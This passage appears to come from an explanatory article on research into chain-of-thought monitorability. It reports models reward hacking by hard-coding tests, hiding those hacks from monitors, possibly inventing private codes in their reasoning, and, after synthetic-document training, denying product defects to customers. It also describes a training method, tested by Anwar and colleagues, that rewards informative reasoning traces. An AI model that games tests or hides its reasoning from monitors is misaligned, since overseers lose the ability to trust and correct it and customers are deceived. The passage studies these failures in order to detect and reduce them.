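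Models that openly described their hacks in their reasoning gave misaligned responses in other tests about three times as often as models that hacked silently. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons about its hacks learns the bad behaviour more deeply, while one that hacks silently may have only memorised a trick.

The setting favoured silent hacking, because the prompt explained the loopholes and the same three tricks worked on every problem. It is also unclear which developers use such a penalty. But the UK AISI researchers found that three commercial models could almost always produce known exploits in several test environments without reasoning first, so this ability, the condition that matters most, is not rare.

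The result complicates the case for training on human text. The penalty keeps the model's reasoning similar to what the starting model would write, and developers use it partly to keep that reasoning legible. Fine-tuning on human solutions between rounds of reinforcement learning would have a similar effect, because people's worked solutions almost never mention hacking the grader. If a model had already learned a hack that needs no reasoning, more human examples might make its reasoning sound honest again without removing the hack. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to treat human-sounding reasoning as evidence of an honest solution.

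### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar and colleagues tried to train for monitorability directly, by rewarding a trace when it makes the model's own output easier to predict. Their method uses no labels of good or bad behaviour and no monitor that the model could learn to satisfy.

For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with outputs $o_1,\dots,o_n$. The reward for attempt $i$ is

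$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. The average of this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does.

Suppose one of four attempts at the median function hard-codes the tests. If its trace states that plan, the hard-coded program might have a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four traces contain the same remarks about sorting a list, the hard-coded program is equally likely after each, so the bracket is zero and the generic cover story receives no credit.

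Two additions make the method safer. It focuses on the least informative three-quarters of the traces, so a model can't raise its score just by improving traces that were already clear. It also penalises changes in the output that follows a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could make its traces informative by inventing a private code, such as using "sort" to mean "hard-code".

The researchers first tested the method on models whose traces had become less useful. In one experiment, they started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to pass visible tests while hiding its hacks from a monitor. It often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the tests. The last column gives the g-mean squared that follows from the average rates:

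| Training | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms | G-mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Informative traces, no limit on changing outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

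The full method reduced hacks that escaped the monitor from 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Longer traces alone helped little. The version without the limit had the best g-mean squared, but it produced five times as many false alarms as the full method and fewer than half as many correct programs, so the score is a poor guide for choosing a model.

Most of the improvement came from the model hacking less often, rather than from its traces revealing more of the hacks. The model already wrote correct code after certain traces, and training made those traces more common. The remaining hacks became easier to spot, but the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of them.

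In a second experiment, training on synthetic documents had led GPT-OSS-120B to hide product defects from customers. The method reduced how often the model denied a defect from 55.6% to 24.5%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of these denials, up from 39.5%.

In the third experiment, the researchers penalised long traces in GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps, and its score for clear and complete reasoning on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered only 24% on AIME problems, which it had not trained on. Simply rewarding longer traces was competitive with their method here, as one would expect when shortening the traces had caused the damage.

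The method also helped with models whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Monitors read partial traces from a distilled seven-billion-parameter model and predicted whether it would comply with a harmful request. One monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points on three benchmarks. Traces became shorter in these tests, so extra length can't explain the gain. Removing the places where the trace had copied the answer also made little difference.

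There is weaker evidence that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. On the science questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in the original model, a change well within the margin of error. On the safety benchmarks, the measured influence of the reasoning didn't improve, although plans in the trace matched the response more often.

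The models generated all the traces used in this training, so monitorability can improve without new human-written reasoning. A harder test would be to return such a model to reinforcement learning with the loopholes still open, because the reward for passing tests would again favour the hack. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established how much of the improvement survives further training.
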